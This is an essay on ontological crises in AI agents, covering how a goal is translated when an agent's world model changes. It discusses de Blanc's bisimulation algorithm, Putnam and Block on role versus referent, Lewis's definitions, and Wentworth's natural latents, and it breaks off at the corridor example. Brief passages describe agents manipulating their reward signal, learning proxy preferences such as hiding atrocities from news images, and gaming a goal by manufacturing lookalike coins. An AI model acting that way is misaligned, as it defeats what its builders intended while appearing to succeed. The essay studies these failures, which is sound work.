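# Translating a goal into a new world model: keeping its conceptual role or keeping its referent

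## Goals, world models and the two parts of what a goal means

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and a goal it could state in the old model is not well defined in the new one. Peter de Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a paper about software agents. He uses "ontology" to mean a world model, meaning the set of things, states and laws an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. People face the problem too, and the usual example is a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of his aims no longer make sense. How to translate a goal into the new model depends on what the goal originally meant, and philosophers of language have argued about that kind of meaning since the 1970s.

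The computer engineer Wei Dai gives the example of a robot built to collect spare change around its owner's house. The basic items in its world model are everyday objects, which follow roughly high-school physics, and it uses a rudimentary psychology for people and pets. Its goal is a utility function, a rule that scores how good each state of the model is. Then a prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function can only handle objects with properties like shape and colour, but the new model supplies particles, so the function throws a domain error and the robot crashes.

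The coins are still under the sofa cushions, and the new model describes them more accurately than the old one did. The problem is in the goal, because the robot's utility function U assigns a real number to each state of the old model, O₀, but is undefined on states of the new model, O₁.

In another of De Blanc's examples, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all. Programmers could avoid this problem by fixing the agent's model, but such an agent would not be very powerful. They could also define the goal over the agent's percepts, since the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for a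 universal agent, works this way and always tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. He instead proposes translating the goal with an algorithm that matches the states of the two models by their structure.

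People mostly get by without translating their goals. Dai says they keep their everyday model and their old values, and add a few heuristics that draw on physics when needed. For example, someone who learns that apples are made of atoms keeps eating apples. Dai doubts that this approach will work in a future of copied and merged minds, where even "self" and "other people" may stop being usable categories.

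Decision theorists also use "utility function" in a weaker sense, in which upgrading the world model breaks nothing. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain rationality axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function with respect to a world model. But *General agents contain world models* (2025), a paper on what an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment, points out that an observer can fit a utility function and world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. They then belong to the observer's description rather than to the agent. A crisis can arise only if the agent itself uses its model to evaluate the world, as the robot does.

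To repair the robot, its owner has to decide which arrangements of particles count as coins. She could look at which camera images triggered the robot's concept *coin*, what the robot concluded from it, and what movements followed, then count as a coin any arrangement that plays the same role. Or she could look at the things the robot had been picking up and count anything of the same kind. In most houses both methods select the same objects. They can differ if a house has a drawer of arcade tokens that fool the camera, because the first method counts the tokens as coins and the second counts only the kind of thing the robot had been picking up.

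### Role and referent

A concept's conceptual role consists of the evidence that triggers it, the inferences it enters and the actions it prompts in an agent's thinking. Its referent is the thing, kind or property in the world that it picks out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) that a concept can have exactly the same role for two people but different referents.

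Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes and rain is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures, but has a long, complicated chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth, Oscar₁, has a counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar₂, with exactly the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. The same sights and tastes make both think "water", and the thought leads both to the same conclusions and actions. But Oscar₁'s word refers to H₂O and Oscar₂'s refers to XYZ, in 1750 as well as in 1950. So a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine what the speaker's words refer to.

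Putnam's reason lies in how people explain such words. A speaker who points at a glass and calls the liquid "water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as this. Whether something is the same liquid is a theoretical matter that may take any amount of investigation to settle, and nobody in 1750 had done the investigating. (The example has a flaw, since human bodies are mostly water and Oscar₂ therefore can't be a perfect duplicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes that Putnam's other cases escape it, such as a Twin Earth where aluminium and molybdenum have changed places.)

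Some philosophers reject Putnam's verdict. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Eddy Zemach held that pointing at a glass of water before modern chemistry could not have singled out H₂O, and that Putnam merely stipulates that it did. Experimental philosophers later tested such stories and found that people's intuitions about them differ. Claims about what an agent's goal "really" refers to are uncertain for the same reasons.

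The opposite case, in which two names have one referent but different roles, is older. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, but for a long time people who used both names did not know it. People use the first name for what they see in the west after sunset and the second for what they see in the east before dawn, so someone who wants to show a child the evening star will go out after sunset. Ned Block makes the same point with Cicero, whom English writers also call Tully. Someone who knows that Cicero was an orator, but not that Cicero and Tully are the same man, cannot use the fact that Tully was an orator.

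### Two-factor theory

If role and referent vary separately, then perhaps a concept's meaning has two parts, as Block (1986) proposes in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*. One part is conceptual role, which is entirely in the head. The other is the external relation between what is in the head and the things or truth conditions it stands for in the world. Block names Hartry Field, Colin McGinn and Brian Loar as holding similar views. Field's version is the most exact, and it uses conditional probabilities. Two sentences have the same role for a thinker just when the thinker gives them equal probability conditional on any further sentence. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, describes Loar as distinguishing a "psychological" content, which factors inside the individual determine, from a "social" content, which depends on the person's natural and social surroundings.

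A concept's conceptual role includes only those of its causal relations that matter to inference, decision and the like. Block compares it with the culinary role of herring, which covers how herring affect human dining and are affected by it, but not any amusement they give to penguins. As an example of conceptual role, a symbol means "if … then" when a thinker who believes "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal" tends to conclude that Felix is an animal on learning that he is a cat, and that Felix is not a cat on learning that he is not an animal.

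Each part of meaning distinguishes cases that the other cannot. Block (1997), in the encyclopedia article *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, illustrates this with Superman. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same external factor, since there is only one man, but different internal factors. When two twins say the same sentence about water, the internal factor is the same and the external factor differs.

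The two parts are also connected. In Block's account, conceptual role determines *how* a word gets its referent, but not which referent it gets. The way people use "water" in their thinking, including their readiness to say that a lookalike would not be water, makes it a word for whatever liquid stands in the right relation to them. Their surroundings determine which liquid that is, so the same role yields H₂O here, XYZ on Twin Earth, and a third substance on a Triplet Earth. The relevant surroundings include those where the thinker acquired the concept. If Oscar₁ were moved to Twin Earth, he would still be thinking about H₂O, at least for a while, and would probably mistake the local liquid for it.

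Sameness of role is harder to define. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not, it is unclear whether they have the same concept. Block knows of no satisfactory test, and expects a scientific theory of meaning to replace "same or different" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. A new world model nearly always brings new inferences, which change some part of every role, so translating a goal into the new model can preserve a concept's role only approximately.

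Block's conceptual roles begin with the stimulation of the senses and end with bodily movement, and he calls them "short-armed". Gilbert Harman's are "long-armed" and extend to the objects that a person perceives and handles, so part of what makes something the concept *red* is its involvement in the perception of red things. Harman therefore needs only one factor where Block needs two. Block tests this on a traveller from Earth who splashes down on Twin Earth and radios home that water surrounds him. If his concept's role includes the liquid he is now perceiving, the message should be true, but Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false. Harman therefore ties the role to the substance the traveller *normally* refers to. For a person who can't tell elms from beeches, he extends the role to the minds of experts who can. Block replies that these additions look like a theory of reference under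 another name. Separating the part of a long-armed role that lies outside the skin from the part inside gives the two-factor theory again.

A translation that kept the whole role of *coin*, in Harman's sense, would already keep the robot's connection with real coins, so talk of a conflict between role and referent would sound confused. But the arcade tokens would still cause the same conflict inside the role, between the part in the robot and the part in the house. Short-armed roles make this conflict visible, so "conceptual role" below always means the short-armed kind.

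### From beliefs to goals

Most of these examples concern beliefs, or sentences that express them, but goals have content in the same way. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats an AI system's goals as the counterpart of desires and its models of the world as the counterpart of beliefs, with utility as the numerical form of desire. A system doesn't need a mind for this to apply. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

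The conceptual role of a goal explains the behavior it leads to, as two of Block's examples show. In the first, he and his twin on Twin Earth each find their trousers on fire while standing in front of a swimming pool. Each thinks "Water puts out fires" and jumps in. Block lands in H₂O and his twin in XYZ, but the same explanation covers both jumps, and it would be odd to look for it in the chemistry of the pools. In the second, a tour bus carries equal numbers of passengers from Earth and Twin Earth. The Earthlings prefer drinking water to petrol. The Twin Earthlings, strictly speaking, do not, because they have no word or thought for water. Nothing in the passengers' genes, or in the stimulation that has reached their bodies, accounts for this difference in preference, and a psychologist who wants to predict what they will order should ignore it.

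The role factor covers what the goal responds to and what it prompts the agent to do, and the referential factor determines what would satisfy it. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ can turn on their taps with the same movement of the hand, but only Oscar₁ gets water. Putnam's paper also discusses gold wedding rings, though to make a different point. Most people who wear one care that it really is gold, though few could test it. If the jeweller cheated, the wearer's wish has failed even if she never finds out. Whether a goal of this kind is satisfied depends on its referent, even when the agent has no way to check.

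The division between referent and role needs some qualification about what satisfies a goal. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, deny the common philosophical view that a desire for something to be the case is satisfied in exactly the circumstances where it is the case. In their example, Millie wants to drink milk, but drinking spoiled milk would not satisfy her desire. They argue that agents tend to do what would satisfy their desires, so what Millie is disposed to do is evidence of what her desire requires. In the terms used here, the referent settles that it must be milk, and part of the role helps to settle what condition the milk must be in.

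An earlier paper by Chalmers, *The Components of Content* (1995), raises a more far-reaching challenge. It holds that the internal kind of content has truth conditions of its own, alongside those that come from the referent, whereas many philosophers who accept such content grant that it cannot be true or false on its own. If Chalmers is right, the internal part of a desire also sets a standard of satisfaction, and a single outcome might meet one standard and miss the other. Kissine's *Direction of Fit* (2007) similarly separates the object of a mental state from the way the mind presents it, and the state's truth conditions from its conditions of satisfaction. Both views keep a role for the referent, but they make it harder to claim that only the referent matters to whether a goal has succeeded.

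### Two meanings of "role"

Writers on goals also use "role" for a concept's place in an agent's utility function, meaning whether the function rewards, penalises or ignores it. This is easily confused with its conceptual role. Suppose a second robot in the house has the same camera and world model as the first, but its job is to keep coins away from a toddler who swallows them. Both robots recognise coins from the same images and expect the same things of them. The first robot's utility function rewards coins in its tray, while the second's penalises only coins within the child's reach. The concept therefore has much the same conceptual role in both robots but a different place in their utility functions. Conversely, a programmer could edit the first robot to collect buttons. *Button* would then take the place of *coin* in the utility function, but would still be triggered by buttons.

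One complication is that conceptual role includes the actions a concept prompts, and the two robots act differently when they see a coin. Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes in discussing whether software agents have beliefs and desires, helps with this. Stalnaker takes believing something to be a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, *whatever they are*, if that belief and one's others were true. The same qualification works for concepts. Whatever the agent actually wants, the action-related part of a concept's role is what the concept would contribute to the pursuit of any goal that involved it, such as where to look, how to grip, and what to expect when the object falls.

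Block's article contains a parallel distinction. One kind of role may make a state a desire rather than a belief, and another may make it a desire for one thing rather than another. A philosopher can accept that desires are whatever plays the desire role in a creature's psychology and still deny that a desire's role determines what it is for.

The distinction matters to the repair of the robot because keeping a concept's place in the utility function is easy and guarantees almost nothing. Any item in the new model can take the place of *coin*, and the robot would run again, but it might collect buttons. To count as a translation of the old goal, the new one has to keep something of its content, which has two parts on the two-factor theory. A role-preserving translation gives the goal's value to whatever plays the old concept's role in the new model, which in the owner's house includes the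 arcade tokens. A referent-preserving translation keeps the goal aimed at the same things in the world, however the new model describes them, and so excludes the tokens. When a change of model forces a choice between the two, which should a faithful translation keep?

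## Finding out whether role and referent conflict

Most changes of model never force that choice, because one translation usually keeps both. Whoever has to repair a goal can check this before deciding anything else. The check is easiest while the old model still runs, because an agent that has used the new one for a while will have picked up new ways of recognising the same things. It goes as follows:

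1. Write down the concept's role in the agent's thinking.
2. Write down its anchor, meaning the samples or causal contacts that tied the concept to its referent.
3. Ask what in the new model fills the role.
4. Ask what the anchor turns out to be, as the new model describes it.
5. Compare the two answers.

For the spare-change robot, the role includes the camera images that make it register a coin, its expectation that the object will be small and hard, and the movement of its gripper. The anchor is the pile of objects in its tray. The owner searches the particle model for every arrangement that would produce those images and behave that way in the gripper, and she finds coins and arcade tokens. Then she looks up the pile in the same model and finds discs of the few alloys that the mint uses. The tokens fit the role but aren't made of those alloys, so this goal's role and referent conflict.

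But the pile may contain mistakes. Suppose three of the 200 objects in the tray were tokens that the robot had mistaken for coins. If the anchor is taken literally, it includes tokens and the conflict disappears. It would be more sensible for the owner to treat the three tokens as mistakes, but that depends on her judgement about what the pile was a sample of, which can't be determined from the pile alone.

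The answers can also agree about everything in the house but disagree about things the robot could bring into it. If the robot can use a workshop, a goal that follows the role rewards it for stamping discs out of scrap metal. The comparison should therefore cover whatever the agent could make or reach, so a more capable agent needs a stricter check.

The comparison can come out in five ways:

| Outcome | Goal in the old model | What the new model shows |
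|---|---|---|
| Role and anchor lead to the same thing | Put the socks away in pairs | A sock is an arrangement of threads, and both answers pick out that arrangement |
| They lead to different things | Collect coins | Coins and tokens fill the role, but the samples were coins |
| Something fills the role, but the referent is gone | Photograph Vulcan, the planet that astronomers once thought was disturbing Mercury's orbit | Curved spacetime accounts for the orbit, and there is no planet |
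| The referent remains, but the role has collapsed | Take cinnabar pills to live longer | Cinnabar is a real mineral, but it contains mercury and poisons people |
| There are several candidates | Keep a particle's mass constant as it speeds up | Relativity has rest mass, which stays the same, and relativistic mass, which grows |

The sock row covers most everyday concepts. A sock need not be a basic item in the new model, as long as someone can work out which of the model's states contain a sock.

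All of this assumes somebody can find the concept inside the agent. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, doubts this is always possible. Hutter's AIXI predicts its inputs by considering computer programs that could have produced them. It might collect diamonds extremely well even if nobody could point to the part of those programs that stands for diamonds. Pärnpuu therefore prefers designs in which an outside observer can locate the agent's categories. With other designs, the owner has to infer the role from what the agent does.

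### Other ways of sorting ontological crises

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published an informal typology in 2011 that sorts crises by how much they damage the utility function. In the mildest case, which he thinks very unlikely, the world becomes incomprehensible to the agent, and the agent is harmless. The danger is low if the change scrambles the utility function so badly that the agent can't affect its value. It is very high if the function is scrambled but the agent can still affect its value, though people may notice the change. Armstrong rates the danger highest when the new function is the old one plus a lot of noise, because that is hard to detect. With only a little noise the danger is still high, but some safety precautions may keep working.

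This typology is about consequences, so it doesn't help with the repair, but it does give a reason to run the check on an agent that seems to be working. A robot that brings back 197 coins and three tokens looks fine, so its owner has little reason to inspect it until the robot finds the workshop.

In his University of Tartu master's thesis, which reprints Armstrong's table, Pärnpuu instead sorts crises by what happened to the model. He argues that researchers have treated several problems as one. Some changes are in *granularity*, where the new model describes the same things in more or less detail. The easiest of these come with bridge laws, which connect terms in the old theory to terms in the new one, as when physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. Changes are harder when one old category corresponds to many new ones. Pain, for example, may be one physical state in a human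 and another in a chimpanzee. The hardest changes, in his view, are between theories like Newton's and Einstein's, which account for much of the same data with concepts that have no logical relation to each other.

A goal belongs in the sock row if a bridge law connects its concept to the new model. Many physical kinds can fill the role of a category like pain, so keeping the role and keeping the referent tend to give different answers. A change like the one from Newton to Einstein leaves several candidates for what the old concept refers to. Pärnpuu also discusses "warrantless" goals, such as fighting disease by killing witches, where the old model got the causes wrong. Microbes do what people thought witches did, so this case is like Vulcan.

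The table misses a problem with his other family of changes, changes of *context*. Suppose an agent builds houses and drives people to work because these things add to economic growth in its environment. Then it learns astrophysics. *House* and *passenger* keep both their roles and their referents, so the agent passes the check. But its environment now includes the whole universe, and one commute adds practically nothing to growth on that scale, so its behaviour may still change completely. Pärnpuu suggests that the agent could simulate whether the wider model makes its original goal easier or harder to achieve, and keep whichever model does better. He admits that the agent would first have to recognise what kind of change it was facing.

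### Two ways of avoiding the question

An agent would not need the check if its goal never mentioned anything the new model could remove. Goals defined over percepts have this property, though de Blanc objects that they aim only at a proxy for what an agent's builders want. In the two-factor theory, such a goal keeps the evidence part of the conceptual role and drops the referent. Someone who wants the taste of coffee loses nothing by this, because the taste is a percept, but someone who wants to collect coins wants the coins themselves.

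Percept goals are also less stable than they look. De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensor and motor alphabets, the symbols it can receive and send, are fixed properties of its body. He leaves open what to do when someone replaces the sensors. If the owner gives the robot a better camera, the set of possible images changes and a goal defined over the old images is undefined for the new ones, so the robot faces another ontological crisis, this time in its sensor inputs.

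The other way to avoid the conflict is never to abandon the first model. A reader replied to Armstrong's typology that an agent can't leave its ontology if its designers write both its utility function and its prior (its initial probabilities for different hypotheses) in that ontology. When the evidence stops fitting, the agent either gets more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, models the new observations in terms of the old ontology. The utility function still applies, but it may no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers intended.

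Pärnpuu uses an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to show how badly this can go. Programmers tell a machine to make as many diamonds as possible, and define a diamond by the bonds between carbon atoms in an atomic model of the universe. The machine then gets evidence of protons and electrons. It may conclude that the world is still made of atoms and that the smaller particles are an illusion in its inputs. In that case it ignores the world it sees and tries to maximise diamonds in other possible worlds, so its owners get no diamonds even though the machine never has a crisis over its goal.

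A richer prior would let the machine believe that atoms are patterns of smaller particles. It would then need a probability for each hypothesis about which patterns are atoms, so whoever writes the prior has to settle the matching. At the end of his paper, De Blanc considers a similar approach, in which the designer specifies one large model, assigns utilities to only some of its states, and has the agent generalise to the rest. The agent could generalise by role or by referent, so this doesn't remove the choice either.

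Dai observed that people keep their everyday model. This works because the model is still roughly right about apples and chairs, but it doesn't help where the model is wrong.

### Values about hidden variables

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why neither escape suits human goals. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person probably won't notice and will rank that world the same as one without a genocide. Any pictures that do show mass graves are likely to come from news broadcasts, and the person will rank those worlds low. The AI may then learn that people prefer genocides to be kept out of the news.

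The rankings are a kind of percept, and the person cares about something behind them. Wentworth calls this a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't observed directly. Trees, rocks and other people's happiness are latent variables because they aren't in anyone's raw sense data. He argues that human values are mostly functions of latent variables, and that they depend on what those variables actually are rather than on anyone's estimates of them. For example, a person can want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even without ever finding out whether that is true.

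A latent variable belongs to a model and may correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, and just believing that they are wouldn't be enough, but ghosts don't exist. Wentworth therefore defines the pointers problem as finding out which variables, if any, in the world or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and what "correspond" means here.

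An AI that wants to help such a person can either use the person's own model, including all its mistakes, or use a better model that may have no variable for what the person values.

Wentworth's point that people care about the real state of things concerns the referent, while his point that the variables are defined only inside a model concerns the role. He doesn't think the two always conflict. Even an alien with a radically different world model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, because examining one tree tells you something about the next. The concept *tree* helps anyone make predictions, which suggests a test for which concepts will survive a change of model.

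### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turned this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same environment with different latent variables. In an ontological crisis, Alice can be the agent before its world model changes and Bob the same agent afterwards.

Both models describe at least two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probabilities for them. Alice's latent variable is Λ. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

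- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. Everything the two have in common goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy.** Each observable alone is enough to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate version, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing either one, written H(Λ | Xⱼ), is at most some small number of bits ε.

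The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. If two chunks of the gas are well separated, you can estimate the temperature very precisely from either one. Once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk give you almost no further information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable also mediates between X₁ and X₂, but they don't otherwise restrict it. They prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

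The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So each value of Bob's latent determines a single value of Λ, which means Λ is a function of Bob's latent.

The converse holds because X₁ is itself a mediator: once you know X₁, X₂ can't tell you anything more about it. Bob could therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever he chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

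The function also computes the old variable from the new ones, which the agent needs because an old utility function takes old states as its input. De Blanc's matching method likewise looks for a map from new states to old ones.

For example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, and the old model explains the results with one hidden number p, the chance of heads. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the other 500. Each half gives an estimate of p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/500), which is at most about 0.022. Both halves therefore give nearly the same estimate, and once you know p, seeing one half doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose a new model drops p and instead describes the coin's shape, the distribution of its weight and the way people throw it. If this model fits the two halves equally well and explains what they have in common, its variables must determine p, at least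 approximately, so a goal like "use the coin that favours heads" carries over.

Grouping the flips into two large batches matters because a single flip gives very little information about p. With 1,000 separate observables, the redundancy condition would fail. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about rolls of a die, and add that their error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows.

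No finite number of flips determines p exactly, so for a precise calculation they use a coarser variable, the median of a batch of flips. A character, Carol, flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips of that coin. At the start, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After she has seen one batch, her uncertainty about the other's median averages 0.058 bits, where one bit would be complete uncertainty between heads and tails. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

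The median isn't a full natural latent, because it doesn't capture everything the batches have in common. It still carries over, because the first half of the proof uses only the redundancy of the old variable. So the main check when translating a goal is whether each part of the evidence is enough to determine the variable the goal is about.

### Goals the theorem does not cover

Many of the things people value fail that check. Wentworth points out that his values depend on what goes on inside things that look the same, such as whether a smiling face is really happy. Two photographs of a face may each show that it is smiling, but neither settles whether the person is happy. A new model could explain everything the photographs have in common by the position of some muscles, without any variable for happiness. The owner may also want one particular coin because it was her grandfather's, although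 another has exactly the same bias and no number of flips could distinguish them. Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent doesn't always exist, and their guarantee doesn't apply when there is none.

Even when a natural latent exists, it may preserve the role without the referent. Suppose the robot's two observables are photographs of the two sides of an object. Each photograph shows that the object is a round metal disc, but not whether it is a coin or a good token. The variable that is sure to survive is *round metal disc*, which includes the tokens. If each photograph came with a precise weight, either observation could separate coins from tokens, and the new model would have to keep the distinction. So the role and the referent survive together when each part of the evidence distinguishes the referent from its lookalikes, which was not the case for Putnam's twins in 1750.

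The assumption that both models make the same predictions is also a strong one for a crisis, since agents usually change models because the old one predicted badly. The theorem allows the models to disagree about other things as long as they agree about X₁ and X₂, but approximate agreement is not enough, as Wentworth and Lorell found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

Their counterexample is a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the channel works, so that the output equals the input. The other is almost certain that it is broken, so that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Yet the natural latent is the whole million-bit message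 for the agent who trusts the channel and empty for the other.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness here, and a commenter agreed that the two agents live in very different worlds. Another commenter doubted that the result was a defect, since one experiment can decide between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read a short paper about it may rightly replace most of their concepts. If that is right, we can't expect an agent's concepts to survive just because the evidence that changed its mind was small. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound for natural latents that they construct in a particular way, but it gets weaker as the number of variables grows, and they call it mediocre.

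It can also be unclear which variable a goal was about. Any two natural latents over the same pair of observables contain the same information, but a world model contains many pairs. In a forum comment, Adragna illustrates this with a collection of dogs. All the dogs share whatever makes them dogs, but the grey, three-legged ones share more than that, and every other subset has its own shared properties too. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words go with which natural latents. An agent translating its own goal faces the same problem, with only the concept's role and its anchor as clues.

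## Translating a goal by keeping its role

When an agent's new model has no place for the concept in its goal, the old model still contains a full account of what that concept did. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis showed how to turn such an account into a definition. He was writing about words like "electron", which scientists introduce together with a new theory. Nobody understands such a word beforehand, so its meaning has to come from the theory.

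### Defining a term by its place in a theory

Lewis gives an example in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). In the drawing room of a country house, a detective explains to everyone how X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names and the detective doesn't define them, but everyone knows that to identify X, Y and Z they would have to find out who did all these things. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, and no other three people did, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

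The general method has four steps:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, T[t₁ … tₙ], where t₁ … tₙ are its new terms. People already understand all the other words in it, which Lewis calls O-terms.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, which gives T[x₁ … xₙ]. Any n things that make this formula true *realise* the theory.
3. Put "there are things such that" in front: ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁ … xₙ]. This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, and it is true whenever something realises the theory.
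4. Let each new term name whatever occupies its place in the one set of things that realises the theory. So t₁ names the first member of the set, t₂ the second, and so on.

The O-terms keep their meaning throughout. They can include "because", "it is a law that" and all of mathematics, and they needn't refer to observable things.

If the detective has made a small mistake, say because Y went to the attic at 11:37 and not at 11:17 as he claims, then strictly nobody fits his story. Lewis thinks the names should still go to the three people who come nearest to fitting, as long as they come near enough and no other three come equally near. He admits this idea is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". In *Naming the Colours* (1997) he writes "or near enough" into the definition. He also accepts, in *Reduction of Mind*, that the line between a poor occupant and no occupant is vague.

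If nobody comes close to fitting the story, X, Y and Z name no one, just as "phlogiston" names nothing. The names still have a meaning, because we know whom they would name if the story were true.

Lewis changed his mind about roles with several occupants. In the 1970s he held that if Green, White and Scarlet fit the story as well as Plum, Peacock and Mustard do, the names it introduces are empty, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. In *Reduction of Mind* he leans towards calling them ambiguous. So an agent that finds two things in its goal's role has nothing to pursue under the earlier rule, while under the later rule its goal refers to both.

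The owner of the spare-change robot could apply Lewis's method to *coin*. Her sentence might be "Coins cause these camera images, anything that causes these images is a coin, and coins feel small and hard in the gripper." If she replaces "coin" with a variable, the kind of thing that satisfies the sentence includes both coins and arcade tokens, so the method yields a role-preserving translation.

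Before Lewis, most philosophers thought that scientists adopt identities such as "water is H₂O" as extra hypotheses because they make the total theory simpler. Lewis argued that such identities follow by logic. If *coin* means whatever fills a certain role, and the new model implies that a certain kind of disc fills it, then coins are those discs. Someone translating a goal therefore needs judgement only to decide what belongs to the role.

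That is hard for two reasons. First, the theory behind an everyday concept is tacit, and Lewis writes that for such theories there is no sharp way to tell which parts are essential and which are provisional. Second, theories change gradually. If we define a term by the current version of its theory, its meaning shifts with every small correction. If we define it by the version that introduced it, we have to accept near-occupants, because once scientists have corrected that version, nothing fits it exactly. On this second view, a historian of physics knows more about the meaning of "electron" than a working physicist does. Lewis found both positions defensible "at some cost" and didn't choose between them. An agent that has revised its model a hundred times has the same choice about which version of the role to keep.

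### De Blanc's algorithm

One of Lewis's examples is a machine that people understand only from the outside. Their theory lists the machine's states and the laws connecting them, such as the law that a certain input in state 1 leads to state 3 and produces a certain output. Later, engineers learn how the machine works inside and look for physical states that obey the same laws. De Blanc's algorithm does the same kind of search between two models, but it measures how good the match is and doesn't require a perfect one.

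De Blanc uses *finite state models*, which have a finite number of states that the agent can't observe directly. At each time step, the agent sends the model a motor symbol (its action), the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol (its observation). The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the observation depends only on the current state. Both dependencies can be probabilistic.

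With n states, m motor symbols and s sensor symbols, a model consists of:

- **m transition matrices**, each n × n. The matrix for action x is Tˣ, where x is a label and not a power. Column j gives the probability of each next state if the agent does x in state j.
- **one output matrix A**, which is s × n. Column j gives the probability of each observation in state j.

A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one. The motor and sensor symbols are the same in both, so they serve as Lewis's O-terms.

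The translation map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. It is a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns. If the old utility function is U, the new one is U∘φ, which gives each new state the average of the old utilities, weighted by φ:

(U∘φ)(new state j) = Σᵢ U(old state i) · φᵢⱼ

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should match them up approximately. He therefore looks for φ together with a second map, φ⁻¹, which goes from old states to new ones and need not be a true inverse.

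His criterion for a good pair of maps is based on bisimulation, a notion from computer science. Two models bisimulate each other when each can stand in for the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, you can translate the starting state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. This prediction should be close to the new model's, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar observations.

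He measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero if the two are the same. If p is certain of one outcome and q gives that outcome a probability of one half, the divergence is one bit. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this total as small as possible:

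Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in his paper has different last two terms, which contain φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. The dimensions in these products don't match, because φ⁻¹ has one column for each old state while A₀ has one row for each sensor symbol. In the text, he writes that A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀, so the formula above uses those comparisons.

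### The corridor

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The old model looks like this:

```
Step left (T₀ᴸ)    Step right (T₀ᴿ)    Observation (A₀)
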